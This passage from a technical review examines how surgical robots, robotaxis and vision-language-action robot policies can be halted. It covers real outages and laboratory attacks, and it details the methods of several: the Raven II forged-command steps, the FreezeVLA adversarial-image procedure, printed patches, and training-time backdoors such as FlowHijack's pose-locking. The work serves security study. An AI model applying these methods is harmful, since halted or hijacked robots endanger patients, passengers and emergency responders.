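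At least one halt contributed to a documented injury. In a chest operation that Alemzadeh and colleagues describe, a failed electronic component caused an error from which the robot could not recover. The surgeon operated the camera by hand instead of switching to a non-robotic procedure. The operation became very long, the carbon dioxide that held the body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues also name inadequate training and troubleshooting as causes.

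Newer figures suggest that serious interruptions are uncommon. *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) lists 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, against an estimated 15.9 million operations. The reports described 21.8 conversions and 2.1 abandoned procedures per 100,000 operations. The earlier data work out to about 45 conversions per 100,000, but changes in reporting make it hard to tell how much the robots have improved.

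Hospitals and manufacturers may also leave many incidents out of the database. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled published studies and found that malfunctions led to conversion in 0.09% of operations, or 90 per 100,000. That is about four times Hsieh and Huang's figure for reported conversions. It put injuries from malfunctions at 0.01%.

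In a smaller study, Ogihara and colleagues reviewed 544 robotic chest operations at one Japanese hospital between 2012 and 2022. The robot stopped suddenly twice, once after it detected abnormal electrical current from a scalpel and once because its power cable had come unplugged. In two other operations, the instruments did not move smoothly. Restarting the system solved all four problems, and the surgeons could continue.

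In the same hospital, a robotic stapler's blade stopped partway through cutting a pulmonary artery. The bedside doctor finished with a manual stapler, and there was no bleeding. The halt came at a dangerous moment but did no harm because someone had a separate tool ready.

Other surgical robots also stop or malfunction. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* reports robot malfunctions in 10 of 295 operations with the Senhance system, although most of the three conversions had anatomical causes. In the review *The Hugo RAS system in gynecologic robotic surgery*, console malfunctions caused two of the six conversions. These numbers are too small to compare manufacturers usefully.

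The fault categories used by Alemzadeh and colleagues do not separate sabotage from ordinary breakdown. A malicious halt could therefore appear as a system error, and we cannot tell from the counts whether any occurred. An appendix to the study's preprint, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015), lists 28 events in which a watchdog detected unreliable communication and eight in which a controller did not receive an expected message in time. Either a loose cable or an attacker interfering with the messages could produce such errors.

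### The Raven II experiments

Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, caused this kind of halt in a laboratory by attacking the Raven II, a two-armed surgical robot built for research. They connected its console to the arms through a network and placed an attacking computer on the same network. Twenty engineering and computer science students used the robot to move rubber blocks on a pegboard.

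Some attacks only made the robot hard to use. When the attackers dropped 55% of individual messages at random, students could still operate it with difficulty, but at 90% it became almost unusable. Three students took 33 to 65 seconds to complete the task without added delay, and 229 to 745 seconds when each message arrived 300 to 700 milliseconds late.

Stopping the robot took much less effort. The messages from the console carried sequence numbers, and the Raven II ignored any message whose number was lower than the latest one it had accepted. Bonaci and colleagues exploited this in four steps:

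1. The attacking computer read one message to learn the current number.
2. It sent a message with a higher number, less than 1,000 ahead. The robot treated the gap as ordinary message loss, and from then on ignored the surgeon's lower-numbered messages.
3. The attacker's message commanded a movement that was too fast or went into a forbidden area. The robot's software responded with an emergency stop.
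4. The attacker repeated the message whenever someone tried to reset the robot, so the robot could not resume work.

The emergency stop worked as its designers intended, because the command was unsafe. A single message was enough to trigger it. If the stop were triggered repeatedly during an operation, restarting the robot, which resolved all four system problems reported by Ogihara and colleagues, would only lead to another stop. The team would have to disconnect the robot from the network or convert the operation.

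The experiment is limited evidence about hospitals. It shows that the attack was possible on the Raven II, a research robot, in 2015. The Raven II accepted valid messages from any source, which Bonaci and colleagues describe as a development oversight that is easy to fix. They do not say how many times they tried the repeated stop, so the experiment gives no success rate. It also gives no evidence that a current da Vinci has the same weakness.

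Encryption and authentication would let the robot reject forged commands. When Bonaci and colleagues tested encryption on a separate computer, memory use rose by about 3 megabytes and processor use did not noticeably increase. However, an attacker could still block or delay genuine messages. Even without an attack, lost communication between the console and the cart may force a team to continue without the robot or end the operation, according to *When seconds matter*, a review of emergencies in robotic surgery.

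If a surgical robot ran on a learned policy, the surgeon would supervise it instead of controlling every movement. In another of Bonaci and colleagues' tests, students adjusted to altered commands within 1 to 1.5 seconds, but they already had their hands on the controls. A supervising surgeon would probably need longer to notice a freeze. Before taking over, the surgeon would also need to know what each instrument was holding, because opening the wrong one could release a bleeding vessel.

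## What a stop does on the road

A robotaxi that stops in traffic usually has only passengers on board, with no trained team at hand as there is around a surgical robot. The people who could move it are somewhere else. Cars keep approaching from behind, so the danger depends largely on where the robotaxi stops and how fast those cars are travelling.

Large numbers of robotaxis stopped in San Francisco in December 2025, in Wuhan in March 2026 and again in San Francisco in July 2026. Published accounts don't attribute any of these halts to an attacker, but the halts give some idea of what an attacker could cause by stopping a fleet.

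### What counts as a minimal risk condition

*J3016* (2021), from the engineering society SAE International, specifies who must bring a vehicle to a minimal risk condition, the stable stop for a trip that cannot continue. At level 3 of automation, a person must be ready to take over and bring the vehicle to this condition if necessary. At level 4, which robotaxi companies claim, the system must be able to reach it by itself.

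J3016's definition allows the vehicle to stop in its current path, move out of the traffic lanes or drive back to its depot, depending on the fault and the surroundings. In BSI's examples, a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged laser sensor might stop at once.

Stanford CIS (2022), Stanford's internet law centre, argues that this flexibility makes the definition circular. If a minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can reach, a system that can only stop in its lane always succeeds. The centre's proposal separates two conditions:

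- The attainable condition is the best state this particular system can reach with its current faults.
- The expected condition is the best state a fully working system could reach in the same vehicle on the same road.

If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, a stop in the lane may be the best that both the driving system and the car can physically do, because no system could move the car. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the system may again be able to do no better than stop in its lane. But the car could physically have reached the shoulder, so the driving system has failed.

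Most halts caused by freezing attacks would resemble the deer collision. A frozen robotaxi's wheels and motor still work, so it is expected to stop outside the traffic lanes if there is room at the roadside.

A robotaxi under attack may not try to reach a minimal risk condition. Under J3016, the fallback meant to achieve that condition begins after a failure that affects driving, or when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for. If an attacker makes the road look blocked, the system may detect neither and wait. If the attack completely disables the driving system, a separate vehicle function may bring the car to a controlled stop, but only along its current path.

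After the San Francisco blackout, Smith wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the term "minimal risk condition" might soon become "mitigated risk condition". He wants the standard to set a minimum for where a vehicle may stop. He also thinks a robotaxi arguably belongs at level 3 if it waits for remote help in a live lane where a human driver would not wait.

California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, measures how long a vehicle stands still. In a filing to the commission, Waymo (2026) explains that a "stoppage event" is a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. This is a reasonable measure of obstruction, but on a fast road a crash can happen long before 120 seconds have passed.

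### Stopping, pulling over or driving on slowly

Suppose a robotaxi stops in a motorway lane and another car approaches from behind at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the car needs

27.8 × 1.5 + 27.8²/(2 × 6) ≈ 42 + 64 = 106 metres

to stop. If a bend or a lorry hides the robotaxi until the car is 80 metres away, the car travels 42 metres before the driver brakes. That leaves about 38 metres, so it hits the robotaxi at

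√(27.8² − 2 × 6 × 38.3) ≈ 17.7 m/s,

or about 64 km/h. Only 3.2 seconds pass between the driver first seeing the robotaxi and the impact. On a city street at 50 km/h, the same driver needs about 37 metres to stop, so 80 metres would be plenty.

Driving on slowly makes this collision less likely, because the driver behind only has to slow to the robotaxi's speed. If the robotaxi continues at 30 km/h, the gap closes at 70 km/h and the driver needs a gap of about 61 metres to avoid a crash. A driver who first sees it at 80 metres has about 19 metres to spare. However, a robotaxi that can't rely on its cameras may hit a pedestrian or a barrier if it keeps moving.

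Stopping on a wide shoulder gets the robotaxi out of traffic. But it may have to cross other lanes to get there, which requires working sensors and a gap between cars. On a narrow shoulder, part of the vehicle may stick out into the lane. Passengers who get out are also close to fast traffic.

Pulling over can injure someone. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her along the road. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually shut down, according to LexisNexis.

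The robotaxi should have stayed where it was, even in a live lane, because a person was under it. Moving to the roadside might have been sensible after a minor collision with another car, but a fallback that always does so would be dangerous in cases like this one.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go, and it waits until someone answers.

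Waymo's filing and the mayor's text messages, which Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) describes, give the following timeline:

- **From 12 pm:** Traffic lights start to fail. For several hours, Waymo's cars cross the affected junctions without notable problems.
- **About 5 pm:** Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level. Remote assistants take longer to answer, and some cars remain stationary at junctions.
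- **5:46 pm:** Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of its cars is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire.
- **About 5:55 pm:** Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up efforts to park its cars or send them back to the depot.
- **8:24 pm:** Mawakana tells the mayor that all the locations are clear and that this had happened before 7 pm. Her teams are still finding new ones.
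- **The next day:** Service resumes, except in areas that still have no power.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to be Waymo's number of stops, since only 829 of the company's cars were in the area.

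The 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes each, or at least 53 hours in total. The cars weren't blocking traffic unnecessarily for all of that time. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion or another stationary vehicle, and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way.

These figures come from Waymo, which was slow to release them. At a hearing in January, the company refused to give the number of stalled vehicles and cited trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It published the number of stops three weeks later, but at a city hearing in March it still declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

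Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. LexisNexis reports that the fleet has more than 2,500 vehicles, so there is about one person for every 36 cars. This may be enough when cars run into trouble independently, but the blackout gave many of them the same problem at once. CBS News also reports that the cars lost their mobile connection, while Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) mentions only the backlog of requests.

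Experts drew different lessons. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been free to proceed without human confirmation. Waymo's cars did cross more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which gives his argument some support. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights, so success at dark signals would be weak evidence that the cars could handle one.

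Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about failed signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request help less often. This should reduce the backlog in another power cut, but a different problem could still make many cars request help at once. An attacker who found a way to cause such requests might stall part of a fleet without hacking any of the cars.

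### The Wuhan outage of March 2026

The robotaxis in Wuhan stopped in more dangerous places. At about 9 pm on 31 March 2026, police there began receiving reports that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were stopping. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 100 vehicles stopped, according to a preliminary police investigation. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

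Police blamed a "system malfunction" without giving details, and Reuters (2026) reported on 1 April that the cause was still under investigation. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cited industry analysts who suggested that a problem with cloud communication or the software could have triggered a built-in "safe stop". If the analysts are right, each car may have stopped as designed, but the designers may not have considered what would happen if 100 cars stopped at once.

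Police reported no injuries, but Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes videos of other vehicles running into the back of some stopped cars. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) also shows a crash scene, with a caption about a driver who came across a suddenly stopped robotaxi. The braking calculation suggests that people could easily have died if an approaching driver had seen a stationary car too late, so the lack of injuries in this outage is little reassurance about the next one.

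Help was slow to reach the passengers. In one car, a message on the screen said that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger pressed the emergency button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone. Another passenger could not reach customer service and waited about 30 minutes for an automated message that gave the cause as a "network issue". His journey, which normally took about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

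Reports differ on how quickly the service recovered. ChinaEVHome wrote that the affected cars were running normally by the morning of 1 April, while TechNode reported on 2 April that Apollo Go had suspended service across the city and was gradually resuming it. China later stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

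An attacker who could trigger the same response might wait until more of the cars were on fast roads. Whether anyone could trigger it depends on the cause, which the police statement did not establish.

### The San Francisco gridlock of July 2026

On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks caused a traffic jam that trapped dozens of Waymo cars near the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of battery, and tow trucks had to remove them, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. The registry gives no exact number.

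People at the scene saw cars standing still for up to 20 minutes. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo's staff and local authorities, mainly the fire department, took several hours to get into the jam and clear the vehicles. Remote assistants could do little for a car with a flat battery, because someone had to tow it. Physical recovery was slow because the roads were full, which was also why the cars were stuck.

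Nobody reported an injury. Trock writes that two Waymo cars caught fire after driving over fireworks, while The Machine Record lists one fire, based on the company's account. The fires had a different cause from the halts, but they show why passengers may need to leave a stopped car quickly.

Waymo said congestion had disrupted its normal operations. Traffic would have been slow even without its cars, so it is hard to say how much of the delay they caused. Mayor Lurie asked California's transportation secretary for statewide rules on autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

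Electric robotaxis keep using power for their computers and air conditioning while they wait. An attacker who kept a car waiting long enough could therefore drain its battery, and a stop that a remote assistant could have ended would then require a tow truck.

### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

A stopped robotaxi can also harm someone nowhere near it. During the December blackout, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. SFCTA does not report what happened to the ambulance's patient.

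In its January filing, Waymo mentioned only two cars that first responders had moved by hand, and the company said it could not speculate about the responders' experience. At the March hearing, it apologised for the disruption.

Calling Waymo also took up emergency workers' time. Dispatchers phoned the company 31 times during the blackout and spent almost three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. Calls to the emergency number had risen by 40% at the same time. San Francisco's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told the hearing that one staff member spent nearly an hour on hold.

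Single cars also cause such obstructions. On 1 March 2026, a stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and the ambulance driver had to reverse and take another route, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. The problem predates the recent mass halts. Fortune (2025) notes that San Francisco's transport and fire officials had flagged dozens of reports of stationary robotaxis blocking traffic before California's regulator approved an earlier expansion of robotaxi services.

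First responders can disengage the driving system and move a Waymo car themselves. The company says they asked for this ability and that it does not want them to use it routinely. Carroll objected that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance". Even firefighters who know the procedure have to stop to carry it out, which delays them on the way to a fire.

A San Francisco supervisor wants to fine companies whose vehicles interfere with emergency operations (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has also urged companies to address the problem (Transport Topics, *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting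 911 calls*).

The blackout suggests that a few badly placed cars can do more harm than hundreds of others. An attacker might therefore target one narrow street near a fire station instead of a whole fleet, but would need a way to stop a car at a chosen place. In March 2026, residents of Culver City, near Los Angeles, reported that Waymo cars repeatedly got stuck on the same right turn, according to FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*. The cause was unknown, but if something at the junction triggered the stalls, someone might be able to reproduce it elsewhere.

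### Injuries that cautious driving prevents

These incidents should be weighed against the crashes that robotaxis avoid. Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It calculates that they were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026, or roughly 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8.

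Waymo produced both the analysis and the comparison with human drivers, so independent confirmation would make the result more convincing. Still, the authorities reported no physical harm from the mass halts, so a large reduction in injuries would easily outweigh the known physical harm.

The figures do not show how many injuries cautious stopping prevented, because Waymo's total also reflects a robotaxi's other advantages, such as not drinking or falling asleep. The total should include injuries when another car runs into a stationary Waymo, because the company counts crashes regardless of fault. But it would probably miss a crash between two other cars that swerve around the Waymo, and it does not measure harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives late. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that also found fewer serious crashes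 but more disruption to emergency services.

Making robotaxis less willing to stop is also risky. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from the state's freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a police vehicle that was deliberately slowing traffic. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled its cars for a software update. Many of the cars at San Francisco's dark junctions could safely have gone ahead, but the car that tried to pass the police vehicle needed to be more cautious.

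For ordinary driving, the evidence favours keeping the cars cautious and making stopped ones easier to move out of the way. Waymo's crash rate is much weaker evidence about deliberate halts, because an attacker can choose to stop a car on a fast road, on a busy evening or on the route to a fire.

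## Attacks that make the policy output no action

The most direct way for an attacker to reliably stop a robot at a chosen moment is to make its policy output no action. FreezeVLA, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2025, does this with small changes to the camera image.

Wang and colleagues use the name "freeze token" for whichever output stands for inaction, such as OpenVLA's do-nothing token or SpatialVLA's end-of-sequence token.

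An early end token makes the output shorter, so this version of the attack shouldn't slow the model down. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, accordingly lists FreezeVLA as denial of action rather than an attack that increases computation. A monitor that checks only for slow responses would probably miss this attack.

### How FreezeVLA changes the image

The attacker has the model's parameters but doesn't know what the user will ask for. An image that freezes the robot when the user says "pick up the cup" may fail when the user says "close the drawer". FreezeVLA therefore computes one image to work with many instructions, and rewords those instructions during the computation to make the robot harder to freeze.

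Let x be the original image, x′ the altered image and p an instruction. The loss is

L(x′, p) = −ln Pr(freeze token | x′, p).

A freeze probability of 1% gives a loss of about 4.6, and a probability of 90% gives about 0.1. The attacker wants a low loss even for the most resistant wording of each instruction:

minimise over x′: Σᵢ max L(x′, pᵢ*), with every colour value in x′ within ε of its value in x.

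Here pᵢ* is any rewording of instruction i, and the maximum picks the wording that resists freezing most. FreezeVLA approximates this in alternating steps:

1. A language model looks at the original image and suggests 20 instructions that would suit the scene.
2. For each instruction, the attack finds the word with the most influence on the loss and replaces it with a synonym. It keeps the new word only if the freeze probability does not rise. It does this ten times.
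3. The attack changes each colour value by 1/255, up or down, in whichever direction lowers the total loss over all 20 instructions.
4. It pulls back any colour value that has moved more than 4/255 (about 1.6% of the range) from the original.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has changed the image 100 times.

The image update in steps 3 and 4 is

x′ ← clip(x′ − α · sign(Σᵢ ∇L(x′, pᵢ*))), with α = 1/255.

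Wang and colleagues write this update with a plus sign, although their overall objective minimises the same loss. Because the loss is defined as a negative logarithm, a minus sign would be consistent with that objective.

Instructions that resist the attack have the most influence on the image. An instruction with a 1% freeze probability pushes the freeze token's score up about ten times as hard as one at 90%. Without the rewording, the attack might use its later steps on instructions that already have a high freeze probability.

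The synonyms come from WordNet, a dictionary database, and the search doesn't check whether the sentence still makes sense. In one example, "put the bowl on the scale" became "put the bowl on the weighing machine" and later "put the bowl on the see cable car". No user would say that, but such wordings can still push the attack toward an image that depends less on the exact instruction.

The procedure tests up to 20 × 10 × 100 = 20,000 synonyms for one image. An attacker would probably have to do this in advance, using a picture of the workspace, and hope the scene looks almost the same later.

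### Why a still camera helps the attacker

If an altered image makes the arm swing left, the next camera image shows the arm in a different place. A wrist camera moves with the arm, so its whole view changes. The old pixel changes no longer fit the new image, so the attack may lose its effect.

Wang and colleagues argue that freezing avoids this problem. If the arm doesn't move, the next image is nearly identical to the last one, so the same pixel changes can freeze the arm again.

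This argument assumes that nothing else moves. A person walking past, a change in the light or a part arriving on a conveyor could alter the image enough to make the arm move again. The attacker also has to add the pixel changes to every new frame, which requires continued access to the camera feed.

### Measured success

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on four suites of ten tasks each from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. In LIBERO-Object, for example, the arm has to put different groceries in a basket, while LIBERO-10 includes longer jobs such as putting two moka pots on a stove. The table shows the average success rates across the four suites, in per cent, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

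| Attack | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random noise | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| One instruction | 20.1 | 17.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 random instructions | 49.0 | 92.0 | 25.4 |
| 20 instructions written for the scene | 70.1 | 93.4 | 49.1 |
| FreezeVLA, random instructions | 65.1 | 93.2 | 54.2 |
| FreezeVLA, instructions written for the scene | 73.3 | 95.4 | 59.8 |

The full FreezeVLA attack has an average success rate of 76.2% across the three models. Wang and colleagues emphasise its gains of 53.2, 78.4 and 57.3 percentage points over an attack that uses one instruction. Most of that improvement comes from using 20 instructions. Compared with the best attack that uses 20 instructions without rewording them, FreezeVLA gains 3.2 points on SpatialVLA, 2.0 on OpenVLA and 10.7 on π0.

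Rewording helps more when the attacker starts with random instructions, adding 16.1 points to attack success on SpatialVLA and 28.8 on π0, but only 1.2 on OpenVLA. An attacker who targets OpenVLA could skip the synonym search with little loss in success. Without random starting instructions, rewording adds 10.7 points on π0. More than half of that gain comes from the LIBERO-Spatial suite, where success rose from 18.4% to 41.1%.

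Wang and colleagues call random noise entirely ineffective, but its rate on OpenVLA was 8.3%, and it reached 16.2% on LIBERO-Spatial. They give no rate for unaltered images, so OpenVLA may sometimes output no action even without interference. The one-instruction attack beats noise by less than 9 percentage points on this model.

In further tests on SpatialVLA, the attack's average success rate rose from 22.0% to 73.3% as the number of scene-specific instructions increased from 1 to 20, with most of the gain in the first ten. At budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, average success exceeded 95%. More image steps also raised success, mostly up to about 200, so an attacker could probably exceed the 100-step rates in the table.

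### From frozen images to frozen robots

These rates are the share of altered images that made the model freeze, not the share of tasks during which the robot stood still. Wang and colleagues altered an image, gave it to the model with the task's original instruction and recorded whether the model froze. They describe the result as "consistent paralysis" but don't say how long it lasted.

The difference could be large. If each new camera frame had an independent 95.4% chance of freezing OpenVLA, the chance of ten frozen steps in a row would be 0.954¹⁰ ≈ 62%, and the chance of 50 would be about 9%. Consecutive frames from a still camera are far from independent, so the real chances could be much higher, but only a test over whole episodes can measure them.

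An OpenVLA arm also needs more than one do-nothing token to stand still, because the model outputs six movement tokens at every step. Anyone who repeats the test should therefore measure how far the arm moves.

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) probably reprints Wang and colleagues' results under a stricter definition rather than supplying the missing measurement. The paper compares many attacks on VLAs and defines a "static" success rate as the share of trials in which the arm stays still throughout. Its FreezeVLA rates for the three models and four suites match all twelve of Wang and colleagues' figures to the decimal, which would be unlikely in an independent rerun. The two papers also share two authors.

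The 59.8% reported for π0 was most likely measured on π0-FAST, the variant that outputs tokens, so it is not evidence that FreezeVLA works on continuous-action models. The original π0 produces continuous actions by flow matching and has no obvious end token to attack. Wang and colleagues describe an end token in their main text but list continuous outputs in an appendix. Li and colleagues give the same numbers under the name π0-FAST.

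As of October 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated FreezeVLA. Wang and colleagues have released at least part of their code, so replication should be feasible.

### Printed patches and altered instructions

With a printed patch, an attacker doesn't need to break into the camera feed. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) place one natural-looking picture in the robot's view and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. They start with a harmless picture, add noise to it and restore it over 200 steps with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. At each step, they nudge the picture towards one that makes the policy output an action the attacker chose.

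The attack minimizes a loss, the squared difference between the policy's action and a target action. In the white-box version, the attacker uses the model's gradients to work out how to change the picture. In the black-box version, the attacker submits random variations of the picture to the policy and sees which ones bring the actions closer to the target. If the target is zero movement, the attacker only has to make the movement smaller and doesn't need a stop token. The attacker must be able to query the policy many times.

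Han and colleagues compute each patch over many scenes and instructions, so it depends less on a fixed view than FreezeVLA's pixel changes do. They tested it on a real Franka arm with one fixed camera. The arm stood still while the patch was in view and resumed moving after they removed it. This is the most direct evidence that an altered scene can halt a physical robot controlled by a VLA.

Their success rates are harder to interpret because they count every failed task. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 100% of tasks with the white-box patch and 86.0% with the black-box patch, but it also failed 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary one. On the long tasks, it failed 67% with the ordinary patch and 80% with the black-box patch, a difference of only 13 points.

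Han and colleagues list these rates next to FreezeVLA's 95.4%, although that figure counts frozen images. They also report 79.3% for a black-box patch in a "physical" setting. That patch came from a model trained on images of real robots, but the test ran in simulation.

Li and colleagues tried a different printed patch on a Franka arm running π0-FAST. The arm failed its tasks in 42.5% of trials, but in their example it lost control and crashed into a rubbish bin, so this isn't a freezing attack. The patch may also not have caused all of those failures. A π0-FAST policy in which they had planted a trigger succeeded only 60% of the time on the real arm when the trigger was absent.

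Attackers can also target the user's instruction. RoboGCG inserts computed strings of text into the instruction, and Li and colleagues report that its static rates were 79.1% on OpenVLA, 6.9% on SpatialVLA and zero on π0-FAST. *SABER* (2026) describes a black-box attack that edits the instruction, but it aims to cause failed tasks, unnecessarily long action sequences and broken safety constraints. A spoken warning about a nearby person differs from these attacks because it gives the robot an apparently good reason to stop.

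Researchers usually leave the perturbation in place for the whole episode. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) points out that such tests don't show whether the robot would recover once the perturbation is removed, which it may not do if the attack has pushed it into situations that its training data barely covered. A frozen arm is probably more likely to recover than one the attack has moved, and so to restart without warning, because it is still where it was when the attack began.

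### Policies without a stop token

If a chunk from π0 or its successor π0.5 has 50 actions with six movement values each, an attacker would have to bring 300 numbers close to zero. This may be easier than it sounds, because the values in a smooth movement depend on one another. If the training data contain pauses, the policy has also learned to output actions that nearly stop the robot.

If the policy outputs changes in position, an output of all zeros keeps the arm in place. If it outputs target positions, zeros can send the arm somewhere else, so the attacker has to make the policy repeat the arm's current position instead.

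*DRIFT* (2026) cites a benchmark in which flow-matching models such as π0 resisted simple adversarial changes much better than OpenVLA did. DRIFT is a stronger attack on π0 and π0.5 that uses a patch in the wrist camera's view to disturb the steps that turn random numbers into actions. The attack is meant to derail the arm's movement, not to hold the arm still.

*BadWAM* (2026) covers world-action models, which predict both how the scene will develop and what the robot should do. The attacker intercepts the camera image and needs to see only the resulting actions. The attack shifts the model's continuous actions and counts as successful if the robot completes fewer tasks, which could result from a halt or from another failure, such as a missed grasp.

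Faulty images don't reliably stop these models either. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) fed π0.5 and GR00T, another VLA, a camera image that had stopped updating. The arm's joints behaved more extremely than when the image went black. A frozen camera feed can therefore cause hazardous movement instead of freezing the robot.

So far, no one seems to have measured how often altered images alone can halt an unmodified π0 or π0.5. This doesn't prove that the models are safe. Han and colleagues' black-box method needs no stop token, so in principle someone could try it on them.

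### Triggers planted during training

An attacker who can influence training can train a backdoor into the policy instead of searching for a weakness in the finished model. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears, such as an object in the scene or a phrase in the instruction.

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in the original, continuous-action π0. One version, pose-locking, makes the policy output the same fixed action whenever the trigger is present, which can paralyse the robot. It is the only backdoor described here that is intended to halt the robot.

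Pose-locking exploits the way a flow-matching model learns. During training, the model sees mixtures of a correct action chunk A and random noise ε:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished action). The model learns the direction A − ε, which leads from the noise to the action. When the trigger is present, the attacker replaces A with a constant action A* and trains the model to head for that instead. An and colleagues do this only for τ between 0 and 0.4. The early error carries through the remaining steps, while most of the model's normal behaviour survives.

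The trigger can be an everyday object, such as an upside-down cup or a potted plant in the background. Pose-locking made 57.8% to 100% of tasks fail with triggers based on an object's state, and 68.9% to 100% with background triggers, depending on the LIBERO suite. In a separate test, only about 10% of tasks failed when the cup was upright or fallen, so the trigger could go unnoticed in ordinary use.

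These rates again count failed tasks, not measured halts. In the suite with the 57.8% rate, the same policy failed 17.8% of tasks without the trigger. The fixed action can also be a home position, in which case the arm moves there and then stays. That movement could be dangerous if the arm is holding something.

The attacker must fine-tune the model and get someone to use it, for example by publishing it as an improved version. This is plausible because many developers build on models that others have released. Someone who downloads the attacker's model may have no reason to test it with an upside-down cup on the table.

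Other planted triggers cause movement. *TMT* (2026) illustrates three of them:

- BadVLA makes the robot move away from the objects.
- GoBA makes it pick up and carry the wrong object.
- DropVLA opens the gripper partway through the task.

Li and colleagues report average "static" rates of 88% to 95% for TabVLA, but the label is misleading because that attack also works by opening the gripper. On the real arm, TabVLA's rate was only 20%, and their example shows the robot dropping a piece of fried chicken. Their own attack, BackdoorVLA, makes the robot carry out a whole task that the attacker chooses.

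Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TrapVLA*, train the robot to close or open its gripper too early or in the wrong place. They judge an attack by the gripper's position when it closes or opens, so a trial in which the arm froze first would not count as a successful attack.

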